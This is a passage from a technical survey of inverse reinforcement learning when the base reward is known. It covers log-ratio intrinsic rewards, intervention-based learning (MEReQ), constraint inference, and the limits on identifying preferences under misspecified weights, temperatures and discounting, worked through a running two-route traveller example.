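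This follows from Cao and colleagues' theorem. If π_b is soft-optimal for r_b at temperature λ, then λ log π_b is also a reward that produces π_b, so it can differ from r_b only by potential shaping. For the base-only traveller, log π_b is −0.313 for X and −1.313 for Y, and the difference of 1 equals the difference in base reward.

Wang and colleagues argue that the penalty therefore balances the old task against the new one, as well as stopping a fine-tuned model from drifting too far. They accept that the conditions may fail in practice and propose setting the temperature and the weight of the old reward separately.

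### The intrinsic reward as a log ratio

The observer can also compute the intrinsic reward directly from two policies. Let π be the agent's observed policy with soft value V, and let π_b be the reference policy, which follows only the base reward, with soft value V_b. Cao and colleagues' formula holds for both:

r_b(s, a) + r_i(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

r_b(s, a) = λ log π_b(a | s) + V_b(s) − γ E[V_b(s′)]

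Subtracting gives

r_i(s, a) = λ log(π(a | s)/π_b(a | s)) + W(s) − γ E[W(s′)], with W = V − V_b.

The terms in W are potential shaping, so the intrinsic reward is, up to shaping, λ times the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability of taking an action to the base-only agent's probability of taking it.

| At A, with λ = 1 | Road to X | Road to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy π_b | 73.1% | 26.9% |
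| Observed policy π | 20% | 80% |
| log(π/π_b) | −1.296 | 1.090 |
| After adding W(A) = 1.296 | 0 | 2.386 |

The log ratios differ by 2.386, the same gap that the likelihood gave. The last row assumes that the intrinsic reward arises at the turning and is zero on the X road.

If the observer has both policies, computing the log ratio requires no list of features, no transition probabilities and no optimisation. But it does require an accurate probability for every action in every state. If a rare action never appears in the data, for example, its estimated log ratio is minus infinity. Using a short list of features avoids this problem by pooling data from many states.

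The same expression appears in direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023. This method fine-tunes a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. The implicit reward of a response is β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π_ref is the model before fine-tuning and β corresponds to the temperature. If fine-tuning raises the probability of one response from 1% to 4% and leaves that of another response to the same prompt unchanged, the first response's implicit reward is higher than the second's by β log 4, or about 1.386β. The prompt term is the same for both responses, so it cancels, as a potential at the starting state would.

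### Learning from a person's interventions

*MEREQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) applies the likelihood with a base reward to a machine that already has a working policy. A person watches it run, takes over when they want it to behave differently, and hands back control when they are satisfied. This takes effort from the person, so the goal is to learn what they want from as few steps of human control as possible.

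MEReQ assumes that the existing policy is soft-optimal for some unknown reward r_b, and that the person's reward is r_b + θ · f. It estimates only θ. The gradient depends on r_b only through the expected features, which MEReQ estimates by running a policy in a simulator, so it does not need an explicit r_b. Residual Q-learning, an earlier technique, trains a policy for the sum of the two rewards using only the existing policy and the added reward.

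1. **Set up.** Start with θ = 0 and the existing policy.
2. **Collect interventions.** Run the current policy under human supervision, and record which steps the person controlled and which the policy controlled.
3. **Check the intervention rate.** If the person controlled less than a chosen share of the steps, stop.
4. **Update the reward and policy.** Estimate the gradient, which is the total of the features over the person's steps minus the total expected over the same number of steps under the current policy. Take a gradient step on θ, then update the policy with residual Q-learning. Repeat until the gradient is small.
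5. **Repeat.** Return to collecting interventions with the new policy.

MEReQ also learns from steps where the person did not intervene. If the policy drives for a while before the person takes over, the method treats the early part of that stretch as behaviour the person approves of and adds it to the demonstrations. It leaves out the last part, which may have prompted the takeover.

The estimate of the expected features averages over ordinary simulated runs, but people tend to take over when something has already gone wrong. If a driver takes over because the car is in the left lane, the first few steps of human control are in the left lane too. This could make the driver's preference for the right lane look weaker than it is.

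Chen and colleagues tested MEReQ on two tasks. In the first, a simulated three-lane highway, the existing policy's reward was 0.4 for high speed and −0.5 for a collision, and the expert's reward added 0.5 for being in the right-hand lane. In the second, a robot arm pushed a wine bottle to a goal. The existing policy pushed at any height, but the expert preferred to push near the bottom, where the bottle is less likely to tip over.

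In most tests, the expert was another trained policy that intervened according to fixed rules, so the researchers knew its true reward. They also ran three trials per method with a real person, who used a keyboard for the simulated car and a handheld controller for a real robot arm. The table gives the average number of steps of expert control needed to reduce the intervention rate to each target. The two methods on the right infer the expert's whole reward, starting from either the existing policy or a random one.

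| Task | Target rate | MEReQ | MEReQ without approved steps | Whole reward, existing policy | Whole reward, random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, simulated expert | 15% | 933 | 965 | 1,336 | 2,005 |
| | 10% | 1,201 | 1,043 | 1,612 | 2,871 |
| | 5% | 2,252 | 1,990 | 4,330 | 4,363 |
| Bottle, simulated expert | 15% | 2,002 | 2,159 | 2,618 | 4,419 |
| | 10% | 2,213 | 2,621 | 2,636 | 4,536 |
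| | 5% | 2,342 | 3,338 | 2,976 | 5,298 |
| Highway, human | 5% | 654 | not tested | 1,270 | 2,482 |
| Bottle, human | 5% | 423 | not tested | 564 | 879 |

MEReQ needed fewer steps than either whole-reward method in every row, but its advantage over the method that starts from the existing policy is often within the uncertainty. With simulated experts, the 95% confidence intervals overlap everywhere except on the highway task at the 5% target. Using the approved steps helped on the bottle task but not on the highway task, where the version without them did better at the two stricter targets.

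MEReQ also needed fewer steps on average than two methods that copy the expert's actions without inferring a reward. In the simulated bottle task, MEReQ policies at the 10% target earned an average reward of −141 per run, compared with −158 for the best copying method and −116 for the expert.

Some of this saving probably comes from information the other methods lacked. MEReQ takes as input the list of features on which the person's reward differs from the existing one. In both tasks there was only one such feature, so the method had to learn how much the expert cared about the right-hand lane, but not which feature mattered. The whole-reward methods had to learn weights for every feature. Outside an experiment, finding out which features differ may take most of the effort. If a driver also disliked high speed and speed was not on the list, MEReQ would attribute part of that dislike to a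 preference for the right-hand lane whenever slow driving and that lane tended to occur together.

### Inferring what is forbidden

An agent may also give up base reward because something is forbidden. A lorry driver might take a longer road because the shorter one has a low bridge. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) takes the base reward as known and infers a set C of forbidden states, actions or features. This amounts to an intrinsic reward of minus infinity for anything in C and zero for everything else.

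Let Z(C) be the sum of exp(r_b(τ)) over all trajectories that avoid C. The probability of N demonstrations is

P(demonstrations | C) = exp(total base reward of the demonstrations) / Z(C)^N

if none of them violates C, and zero otherwise. The demonstrations and the base reward are fixed, so the most likely C is the one that makes Z(C) as small as possible without forbidding anything the agent did. In other words, it rules out the trajectories that the base-only agent would have been most likely to take.

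If all 100 of the traveller's trips had gone through Y, the best explanation would be that X is forbidden, which raises the probability of each trip from 27% to 100%. An ordinary feature weight would grow without limit on the same data. But 20 of the actual trips went through X, so X can't be forbidden, and the best model of this kind has no constraints and predicts that 27% of trips go through Y. It can't represent a preference of 2.386.

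Maximising the likelihood over every possible set would forbid everything that the agent never did. Scobee and Sastry therefore add constraints one at a time, each covering a single state, action or feature:

1. **Predict.** Compute the soft-optimal policy for the base reward and the constraints found so far.
2. **Find candidates.** For each state, action and feature that never appears in the demonstrations, compute the share of predicted trajectories that include it at least once.
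3. **Add a constraint.** Choose the candidate with the largest share.
4. **Stop or repeat.** Keep the constraint and continue if it reduces the divergence between the demonstrations and the model by more than a threshold. Otherwise, discard it and stop.

Finding the best combination of constraints is computationally hard, but after two rounds this greedy search is guaranteed to rule out trajectories with at least 75% of the total probability that the best pair of constraints would rule out. The guaranteed percentage falls towards 63% as the number of rounds grows.

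The threshold determines which constraints the algorithm can find. If a share u of the predicted trajectories would violate a constraint, adding it multiplies Z(C) by 1 − u and reduces the divergence by −log(1 − u). Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 in their main examples, so the algorithm adds a constraint only if more than about 9.5% of predicted trajectories would violate it. In a simulated 9-by-9 grid, the algorithm missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left because the agents were heading for the bottom-right corner and would hardly ever have made that move even without the ban.

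This cut-off does not depend on the number of demonstrations, so small samples cause false positives. Suppose each trajectory has a 10% chance of visiting a permitted state. With five demonstrations, the state will be missing from all of them 59% of the time, and the algorithm may then wrongly classify it as forbidden. With 100 demonstrations, this almost never happens. In the simulated grid, false positives became less common with more demonstrations and with higher thresholds.

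Scobee and Sastry also tested the algorithm on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and recorded each walk as a path through the squares. They didn't know the walkers' base reward, so they first estimated it from walks across the same floor without the obstacle, using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They then used the walks with the obstacle to infer which squares were forbidden.

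The algorithm detected the obstacle in the middle of the floor. It missed some of the squares the obstacle covered, but the squares it marked made walking through the missed ones unlikely. It also marked three squares that the obstacle did not cover. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle, but could also have added more of these errors.

The walking experiment suggests that learning from behaviour before something changes is a practical way to obtain a base reward. The inferred constraints then describe the change. However, any other difference between the two sets of walks could also show up as a constraint.

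### A penalty or a ban

A ban or a large enough penalty can explain why a strict maximiser never enters a state. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two paths. The shorter path earns 10 and passes through a particular state, while the longer one earns 9 and avoids it. The expert always takes the longer path. Either a ban on the state or a penalty of 1.5 for entering it would explain this.

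If the reward for the longer path falls to 8, the two explanations give different predictions. With the penalty, the shorter path is worth 8.5, so the agent should switch to it, while with the ban it should stay on the longer path. The better prediction depends on whether the state is really forbidden, which can't be determined from the original demonstrations.

Scobee and Sastry's method is strict in another way, because a single demonstration that violates a constraint rules that constraint out. If one driver in 100 exceeds the speed limit, the algorithm can't infer the limit. The method also relies on the deterministic trajectory formula. According to Liu and colleagues, McPherson and colleagues extended the approach to random environments in 2021 using maximum causal entropy.

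### From grids to simulated robots

Testing states and actions one by one is impractical if they are continuous, such as the position and joint angles of a robot. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of constraints with a neural network ζ(s, a), which outputs a number near 1 if an action is allowed and near 0 if it is forbidden. For a whole trajectory, ζ(τ) is the product of these numbers. At temperature 1, the model is

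p(τ) = exp(r_b(τ)) ζ(τ) / Z = exp(r_b(τ) + log ζ(τ)) / Z.

This is again the likelihood with a base reward, where log ζ is the intrinsic reward. The gradient is the average of ∇ log ζ over the demonstrations minus its average under the model. Anwar and colleagues add a penalty that pushes ζ towards 1, so that the network doesn't rule out everything absent from the demonstrations. They alternate between updating ζ and training a policy to earn base reward under the current constraints. Importance sampling lets them update ζ several times before retraining the policy.

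In one test, an agent earned 3 points each time it moved onto a golden tile on a rectangular track. It was meant to drive round the track, but an agent trained on the points alone stepped back and forth on the same tile. In two other tests, simulated robots earned reward for distance travelled, and going backwards was easier for them. The experts could not go backwards beyond a certain line. The method learned to behave about as well as the experts in all three tests. A competing method, which used adversarial training to learn a term log ζ and added it to the known reward, did equally well.

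The two methods differed when the researchers transferred constraints learned from a four-legged robot to a simple point-shaped robot with a different goal and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Only the constraints from Anwar and colleagues' method allowed the new robots to match expert performance. With the competing method's constraints, the new robots committed no violations but earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraints, probably because the constraints also ruled out harmless behaviour. This difference had not appeared in performance on the original robot.

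To transfer the constraint to the point-shaped robot, the researchers retrained the constraint network on position alone, because the robots had nothing else in common. This prevented the network from treating features of the four-legged robot's body as part of the rule, but it required the researchers to know that the rule was about position.

### Several experts with different preferences

If the demonstrators want different things, no single base reward fits them all. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* addresses this by learning the reward weights together with the constraints. The method assumes that there are K types of expert, each with its own weights, and that the same states are forbidden to all of them. The observer chooses K but does not know which expert produced which trajectory.

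The method cycles through three updates. It estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each type, then adjusts each type's weights by feature matching, giving more influence to trajectories that probably belong to that type. It then adds forbidden states with a greedy search like Scobee and Sastry's.

On a 5-by-5 grid with two types of expert, one preferring grass and the other rocks, the method inferred the constraints with a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method and 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood method that treats the reward as known. Modelling the two types separately can explain little of this improvement. In a separate test over 50 random data sets, the error was 0.023 with two types and 0.027 with one, a small difference compared with the variation between data sets. Fitting the reward to the demonstrations instead of fixing it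 in advance may have mattered more.

Learning the reward and constraints together also makes it harder to distinguish dislike from prohibition. In one demonstration, the method correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary tiles that neither expert had visited, and it gave water a negative weight for both types of expert. Once water is forbidden, no permitted trajectory crosses it, so its weight has no effect on the likelihood, and we cannot tell from the data whether the experts would dislike water if they were allowed to cross it.

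## Why knowing the base reward does not make the intrinsic reward unique

The methods for a known base reward return a single intrinsic reward because the observer chose a list of features or a stopping rule in advance. Without such restrictions, the intrinsic reward is as ambiguous as the total reward.

Subtracting the base reward from the formula in Cao and colleagues' theorem gives

r_i(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − r_b(s, a) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

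where v can be any function of the state. The subtraction shifts every candidate by the same amount, so one free number per state remains. We worked out this result and the next two, on weights and temperatures, as consequences of the theorem. They are not published theorems themselves.

At λ = 1, all of these intrinsic rewards make the traveller go through Y on 80% of trips:

| Explanation | A to X | A to Y | X to G | Y to G |
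|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the road into Y | 0 | 2.386 | 0 | 0 |
| Likes the road out of Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.386 |
| Dislikes the road into X | −2.386 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Likes every road to some extent | 0.5 | 2.386 | 0.5 | 1 |

The observer can rule out an intrinsic reward of zero, because with the base reward alone only 27% of trips would go through Y. But the figure of 2.386 depends on the observer's assumptions about how much weight the traveller gives the base reward and how randomly the traveller chooses.

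### An agent that gives the base reward a different weight

Suppose the agent's total reward is really w r_b + r_i, where w is the weight that the agent gives the base reward. An observer who assumes that w is 1 subtracts r_b once, so up to shaping the estimate is

estimated r_i = r_i + (w − 1) r_b.

If the agent doesn't care about the base reward, w is 0 and the estimate includes −r_b, so indifference to the base reward looks like an intrinsic aversion to it. For example, suppose the base reward is minus the travel time in hours, and route X takes one hour while route Y takes two. A traveller who doesn't care about travel time and has no other preference takes each route equally often. Someone who cared about time would take Y on only 27% of trips, so the observer infers that Y's intrinsic reward is higher by 1, as if the traveller enjoyed the extra hour.

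If w is 2, the observer makes the opposite error. A traveller with no other preference goes through X on 88% of trips, and the observer infers an intrinsic liking for short trips on top of the known one.

When 80% of trips go through Y, the true intrinsic preference for Y is 1.386 + w, where w is the weight the traveller gives the base reward. It is 1.386 for a traveller who ignores the base reward (w = 0) and 3.386 for one who gives it double weight (w = 2), but the estimate is 2.386 for both because it is calculated with w = 1.

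This is a mistake only if the observer treats (w − 1) r_b as a separate motive, such as a fondness for the Y road, that would stay the same if the base reward changed. If "intrinsic" means everything missing from the known reward, then (w − 1) r_b is part of the intrinsic reward by definition.

A restricted list of features can prevent this confusion. Let the intrinsic reward be θ · f, and fit w together with θ. Two pairs (w, θ) and (w′, θ′) produce the same policy exactly when

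(w − w′) r_b + (θ − θ′) · f

is a potential-shaping term. If w and w′ differ, we can divide by w − w′ and find a combination of the features that equals r_b up to shaping. The behaviour therefore determines w exactly when no combination of the features equals the base reward up to shaping.

With only two routes, this condition fails for the feature "went through Y". The base reward of a trip is −2 if it goes through Y and −1 otherwise. The −1 that all trips share has no effect on the choice, so the base reward is a multiple of the feature, up to shaping.

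The condition holds on the forked Y road, where the lanes have base rewards of −2 and −3, if "went through Y" is still the only feature. Both lanes then have the same intrinsic reward, so the traveller uses the better lane e^w times as often as the worse one. This makes w about 1 if 58% of trips use the better lane and 22% the worse one, and 0 if 40% of trips use each lane.

Adding the feature "used the worse lane" makes the base reward a combination of the features again. An even split between the lanes could then come from a traveller who ignores time, or from one who cares about time but likes the slower lane. With the single-feature model, we can identify w only by assuming that the traveller likes both lanes equally, and we can't test that assumption using the split between the lanes.

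### An agent that chooses more or less randomly

A soft-optimal agent's policy depends only on its reward divided by the temperature λ. When the whole reward is unknown, setting λ = 1 is therefore a harmless choice of units, and Cao and colleagues note that maximum-entropy methods in effect do this. If the true temperature is λ, the observer recovers the total reward divided by λ, which ranks all policies in the same order as the total reward.

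A known base reward has units of its own, such as hours or pounds, so λ = 1 becomes a claim about the agent. An observer who assumes it gets

estimated r_i = (r_b + r_i)/λ − r_b = r_i/λ + (1/λ − 1) r_b.

If the traveller's true temperature is 0.5, an 80–20 split means the total reward favours Y by 0.5 × 1.386 = 0.693. The base reward favours X by 1, so the true intrinsic preference for Y is 1.693. An observer who assumes λ = 1 estimates this preference as 2.386. The formula gives the same figure, since 1.693/0.5 − 1 = 2.386.

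The choice of units alone can change the answer. An observer who measures time in hours and sets λ = 1 finds that the intrinsic preference for Y is worth 2.386 hours, or about 143 minutes. Another observer measures the same trips in minutes and also sets λ = 1. The base reward is then 60 higher for X than for Y, so the intrinsic preference for Y is worth 61.4 minutes.

In this example the error changes the size of the intrinsic preference but not its direction, because a traveller who usually takes the worse route must have some other reason to favour it. If the traveller usually takes the better route, the direction can change too. Suppose 80% of trips go through X. The total reward is then 1.386λ higher for X than for Y, and the base reward contributes 1 of this difference. At λ = 1 the intrinsic reward is 0.386 higher for X, while at λ = 0.5 it is 0.307 higher for Y. At λ of about 0.72,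 the base reward alone explains the behaviour.

If both the weight and the temperature are wrong, the estimate is r_i/λ + (w/λ − 1) r_b. On the forked road, the split between the lanes therefore determines only the ratio w/λ. The observer can also estimate θ/λ from the share of trips through Y. Dividing θ/λ by w/λ gives θ/w, the number of hours the traveller would give up to go through Y. An observer who needs only this exchange rate doesn't have to know the temperature λ, provided the features meet the condition above.

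### Other errors in the behavioural model

Cao and colleagues' theorem shows that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward, whatever process produced it. If the observer lets the reward take any value for each state and action, the fit is perfect even when the agent does not choose actions as the soft-optimal model assumes. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the behavioural model is right. When the base reward is fixed, only the intrinsic reward can adjust, so all of the error from a wrong behavioural model ends up in the estimate of the intrinsic reward.

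In every row of this table, 80% of trips go through Y, and the observer assumes a soft-optimal traveller with w = 1 and λ = 1:

| What is true of the traveller | True intrinsic preference for Y | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The observer's model is right | 2.386 | 2.386 |
| Ignores the base reward | 1.386 | 2.386 |
| Has a temperature of 0.5 | 1.693 | 2.386 |
| Ignores the second step of each route | 1.886 | 2.386 |
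| Believes the X route costs 3.386 instead of 1 | 0 | 2.386 |
| Takes Y out of habit on 73% of trips, and otherwise follows the base reward | 0 | 2.386 |

The traveller who ignores the second step sees a base reward that favours X by only 0.5, so a smaller intrinsic preference at the turning produces the same behaviour. The traveller with the mistaken belief may not have heard that roadworks on the X road have finished.

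Rawat and Rust describe inverse reinforcement learning and its economic counterpart as ways to infer the preferences of people who act on beliefs about how their actions affect outcomes. An observer who assumes that people know the real costs will mistake their ignorance of those costs for a preference.

These errors don't affect predictions on the same roads, where the base reward plus the estimate gives 80% in every row. Rawat and Rust cite a system for Google Maps that learned a route preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. A system like this can make useful recommendations without separating drivers' tastes from their habits and out-of-date beliefs.

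### How much error the total reward can tolerate

Skalse and Abate analyse how wrong a behavioural model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. Let f be the observer's model and g the process that really turns the agent's reward into behaviour. They call f robust to g if four conditions hold:

- every reward that the observer could infer from behaviour produced by g is equivalent to the true reward;
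- f can explain every policy that g can produce;
- if f were correct, every reward the observer could infer would also be equivalent to the true one;
- f and g are different.

Equivalence between rewards has two definitions here. The strict one requires two rewards to rank all policies in the same order, while the looser one requires only that they have the same optimal policies.

Under the strict definition, the soft-optimal model is robust only to a wrong temperature. The true temperature may even depend on the agent's reward in a way the observer doesn't know. Skalse and Abate prove the same result for the older action-based model. The model of a strict maximiser isn't robust to any error under either definition.

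The looser definition lets the action-based model tolerate more processes, namely any that give every action a nonzero probability and the best actions the highest. Skalse and Abate found no comparably simple description of the processes tolerated by the soft-optimal model, in which the entropy bonus can make an inferior action more likely than the best one.

Under the strict definition, the soft-optimal model is robust only to a wrong temperature, which multiplies the total reward by a positive number and so leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This robustness doesn't carry over to the intrinsic reward, because subtracting the known r_b leaves r_i/λ + (1/λ − 1) r_b, which is generally not a positive multiple of r_i. The traveller who goes through X on 80% of trips is a counterexample, because the inferred intrinsic preference changes direction with the assumed temperature.

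A wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can distort even the total reward. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. However small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible, and at that distance the two rewards are nearly unrelated. (For the discount factor, they assume an environment in which actions make some difference to what happens next.)

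Suppose the base reward includes a refundable deposit of 100, which the traveller pays on entering Y and gets back on leaving one step later. An observer who assumes no discounting treats the deposit as free. For a traveller with a discount factor of 0.99 it costs 1, and the observer mistakes the traveller's reluctance to pay for an intrinsic dislike of Y. With a deposit of 10,000, the cost would be 100. Because rewards can contain payments of any size that nearly cancel, any error in the discount factor, however small, can produce a large error in the inferred intrinsic reward.

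Most real base rewards don't contain such large cancelling terms, and an observer can exclude some of the worst cases by restricting which rewards they consider. For example, the proof for wrong transition probabilities doesn't apply if the reward depends only on the state and action. But Skalse and Abate warn that a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it, and the model may still be sensitive to errors for other reasons. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them. This result is more encouraging than the worst case, in which reducing the model's error doesn't improve the guarantee.

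Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed policy, such as those from a finite sample. They prove that under any continuous behavioural model, two policies can be arbitrarily close even though the rewards behind them are opposite. Their proof relies on rewards very close to zero. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't help, because shaping can make a reward large without affecting behaviour.

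The intrinsic reward has the same weakness when it is small. With the base reward alone, 26.9% of trips go through Y, so an observed share of 27.1% implies an intrinsic preference of 0.01 for Y, while 26.7% implies a preference of 0.01 for X. Skalse and Abate's distance doesn't depend on scale, so these two intrinsic rewards would count as opposites, although they produce almost the same choices on these roads. An observer therefore shouldn't rely on the direction of an intrinsic preference this small.

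### Discounting that makes preferences change

Most methods assume exponential discounting, with weights of γᵗ. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with weights of 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. These weights fall quickly at first and more slowly later. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, explain that under any non-exponential discounting, an agent can change its mind about a plan simply because time has passed.

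In one example, buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16, and the benefits afterwards give 30. With k = 1, the plan to buy the membership, exercise and enjoy the benefits is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, while going home is worth 0, so the plan is better. After buying the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is now better.

The agent's behavior depends on how it handles this change. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee it, so it buys the membership and then goes home. A "sophisticated" agent foresees it and never buys. A "resolute" agent sticks to the original plan and exercises.

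An observer who knows these rewards but assumes exponential discounting can't explain the naive agent as a strict maximiser of the base reward, because buying a membership and going home loses 1 at any discount factor, while going straight home loses nothing. The observer would have to add an intrinsic reward for buying gym memberships.

Modelling the discounting correctly would avoid this error but would not make the reward unique. Skalse and Abate study versions of the naive and sophisticated agents that choose with some randomness, in environments where every episode ends after a limited number of steps. Each agent's behaviour determines the reward only up to a form of potential shaping that depends on how the agent discounts. In nearly all such environments, every reward has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting,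 unless γ equals the weight that the agent gives to the next step.

For example, suppose the traveller has a temperature of 1 and gives the second step half weight, as hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 does. The base reward then favours X by 0.75, so an 80–20 split requires an intrinsic preference of 2.136 for Y. One explanation is a pleasure of 2.136 on the road into Y. Another is a pleasure of 6.136 on the way in, followed by a displeasure of 8 on the way out. Someone planning the trip for the traveller without discounting would choose Y under the first explanation and X under the second. Knowing both the base reward and the traveller's discounting doesn't help to decide between them.

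These results assume that the observer knows how the agent discounts. In our reading of the gym example, the observer assumes the wrong discount function, a case that Skalse and Abate leave to future work.

### Whether simplicity can separate preference from irrationality

Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who doesn't trust any particular behavioural model can't solve the problem by inferring the model and the reward together and choosing the simplest combination that fits.

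We can describe an agent as a reward and a "planner", which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner therefore includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. For any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. So even an observer who knows the agent's entire policy can't rule out any reward.

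Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this limit, because a short program can build each of them from the policy:

- a reward of zero, with a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward;
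- a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that always takes the lowest immediate reward.

If a planner and a reward R fit the behaviour, then −R also fits it when paired with a planner that flips the sign of the reward and then plans in the same way. The two sign changes add very little to the program, so preferring simpler programs hardly helps to distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

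Knowing the base reward doesn't solve this problem. The negative of the total reward, −r_b − r_i, equals r_b plus an intrinsic reward of −r_i − 2r_b. If the traveller has an intrinsic preference of 2.386 for Y, negating the total reward gives an intrinsic preference of 0.386 for X. Together with the base reward, this makes X better by 1.386, and the traveller takes Y, the worse route, on 80% of trips.

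To complete their argument, Mindermann and Armstrong need the explanation that people would consider reasonable to be more complex than the absurd ones. They informally conjecture that it is, mainly because a realistic account of human irrationality contains a lot of detail. In one experiment on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify the strength of the bias in each case. They argue that much of this detail can't be inferred from behaviour alone, because judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person.

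One objection is that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that the true explanation would be the simplest in a language designed to describe it with a single symbol. They reply that any reasonable language can express operations such as reversing a sign in a short program, but accept that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

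The exact length of these programs also matters, because under the usual simplicity prior each additional bit halves the probability of an explanation. A difference of only 10 bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1, so the prior could still favour the true explanation over its mirror image. But if the conjecture is right, the prior would favour the absurd explanations over both, because the true explanation needs a longer program than they do.

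The most practical reply is that people infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong respond that people must share assumptions about rewards and rationality that they didn't learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few of them would let an observer infer the rest from data. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model from data and, according to Skalse and Abate, concluded that the approach faces significant practical challenges.

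Assuming that the traveller is roughly soft-optimal is a normative assumption of this kind. It excludes a traveller who usually takes the worse route, but not one who ignores the base reward or has a temperature of 0.5.

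## What goes wrong when the inferred reward is added to a base reward

People usually infer an intrinsic reward so that they can add it to a base reward and work out the resulting behaviour. A council might want to know how many travellers would still go through Y if it introduced a toll, or an engineer might want a robot to run a new errand while respecting its owner's habits. The base reward may differ from the one the agent faced when it was observed. Since many intrinsic rewards fit the same observed behaviour, the result is reliable only if they all lead to the same answer.

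### When the ambiguity cancels

Write F_v for the potential-shaping term of a function v:

F_v(s, a) = v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

Shaping terms form a linear space, because the sum of two shaping terms is a shaping term, F_v + F_u = F_(v+u), and so is any multiple of a shaping term.

If the agent is soft-optimal and the observer's behavioural model is right, the estimated intrinsic reward is r_i + F_v for some unknown v. Suppose the base reward then changes from r_b to r_b′. Adding the estimate gives

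r_b′ + (r_i + F_v) = (r_b′ + r_i) + F_v.

The bracketed term on the right is the agent's actual total reward after the change. Shaping doesn't affect a soft-optimal policy, so the observer predicts the agent's new behaviour exactly without knowing v.

For example, suppose the council charges a toll of 2 on the road from Y to G. The base reward for a trip through Y falls from −2 to −4. A reward's gap is its value for a trip through Y minus its value for a trip through X. The base gap falls from −1 to −3 and the intrinsic gap is still 2.386, so the total gap is −0.614 and the forecast is that 35% of trips go through Y. The forecast is the same whether the observer attributes the 2.386 to the road into Y, to the road out of Y or to a dislike of X.

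Shaping also preserves the ranking of policies, so a robot that strictly maximises r_b′ plus the estimate will do what is best under r_b′ + r_i. The shaping term still cancels if the robot's designer gives the estimate a different weight, because the weight only scales the term.

The cancellation holds only if the transition probabilities and discount factor are unchanged, since both appear in F_v. It also requires the right temperature and a soft-optimal agent.

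### Residual Q-learning

Residual Q-learning, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on a related fact. It starts with a policy π_b that is soft-optimal for an unknown reward r_b at temperature λ. It aims to find the soft-optimal policy at temperature λ′ for w r_b + r_i, where r_i is a known additional reward and w is a chosen weight. MEReQ used this technique to update its policy after each round of interventions.

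Let Q_b and Q be the soft Q-functions for the old and new rewards, and let Q_R = Q − wQ_b be the residual. Wang and colleagues give its recursion, which for a finite set of actions is

Q_R(s, a) = r_i(s, a) + γ E[ λ′ log Σ exp( (Q_R(s′, a′) + wλ log π_b(a′ | s′)) / λ′ ) ],

where the sum runs over the next actions a′. The new policy is proportional to exp((Q_R + wλ log π_b)/λ′).

The recursion does not contain the unknown r_b, because subtracting wQ_b from the soft Bellman equation for Q cancels it. The subtraction leaves r_i plus the discounted average of V − wV_b at the next state. Because λ log π_b = Q_b − V_b, we have Q − wV_b = Q_R + wλ log π_b, so the logarithm in the recursion is V − wV_b.

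Suppose the existing policy π_b is the base-only traveller's, which goes through Y on 26.9% of trips, and the additional reward for entering Y is 2.386. With λ = λ′ = w = 1, Q_R at A is 0 for X and 2.386 for Y. Adding log π_b gives −0.313 for X and 1.073 for Y. The difference is 1.386, so the new policy goes through Y on 80% of trips.

The technique requires the same conditions as the cancellation. The term λ log π_b equals r_b plus a shaping term only under the transition probabilities and discount factor for which π_b is soft-optimal, so a policy from the old roads cannot safely replace the reward on new ones.

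*Residual-MPPI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to larger problems, adapting a policy while it runs, without retraining it. The planner samples sequences of actions close to those of the existing policy, scores each by the additional reward plus a multiple of log π_b, and averages them, giving more weight to those that score higher. In tests on simulated robots, the additional rewards included a penalty on the angle of one joint, as if its motor were broken, and a bonus for height. The adapted policies did much better on the added task and about as well as before on the original one. A version without log π_b balanced the two tasks less well.

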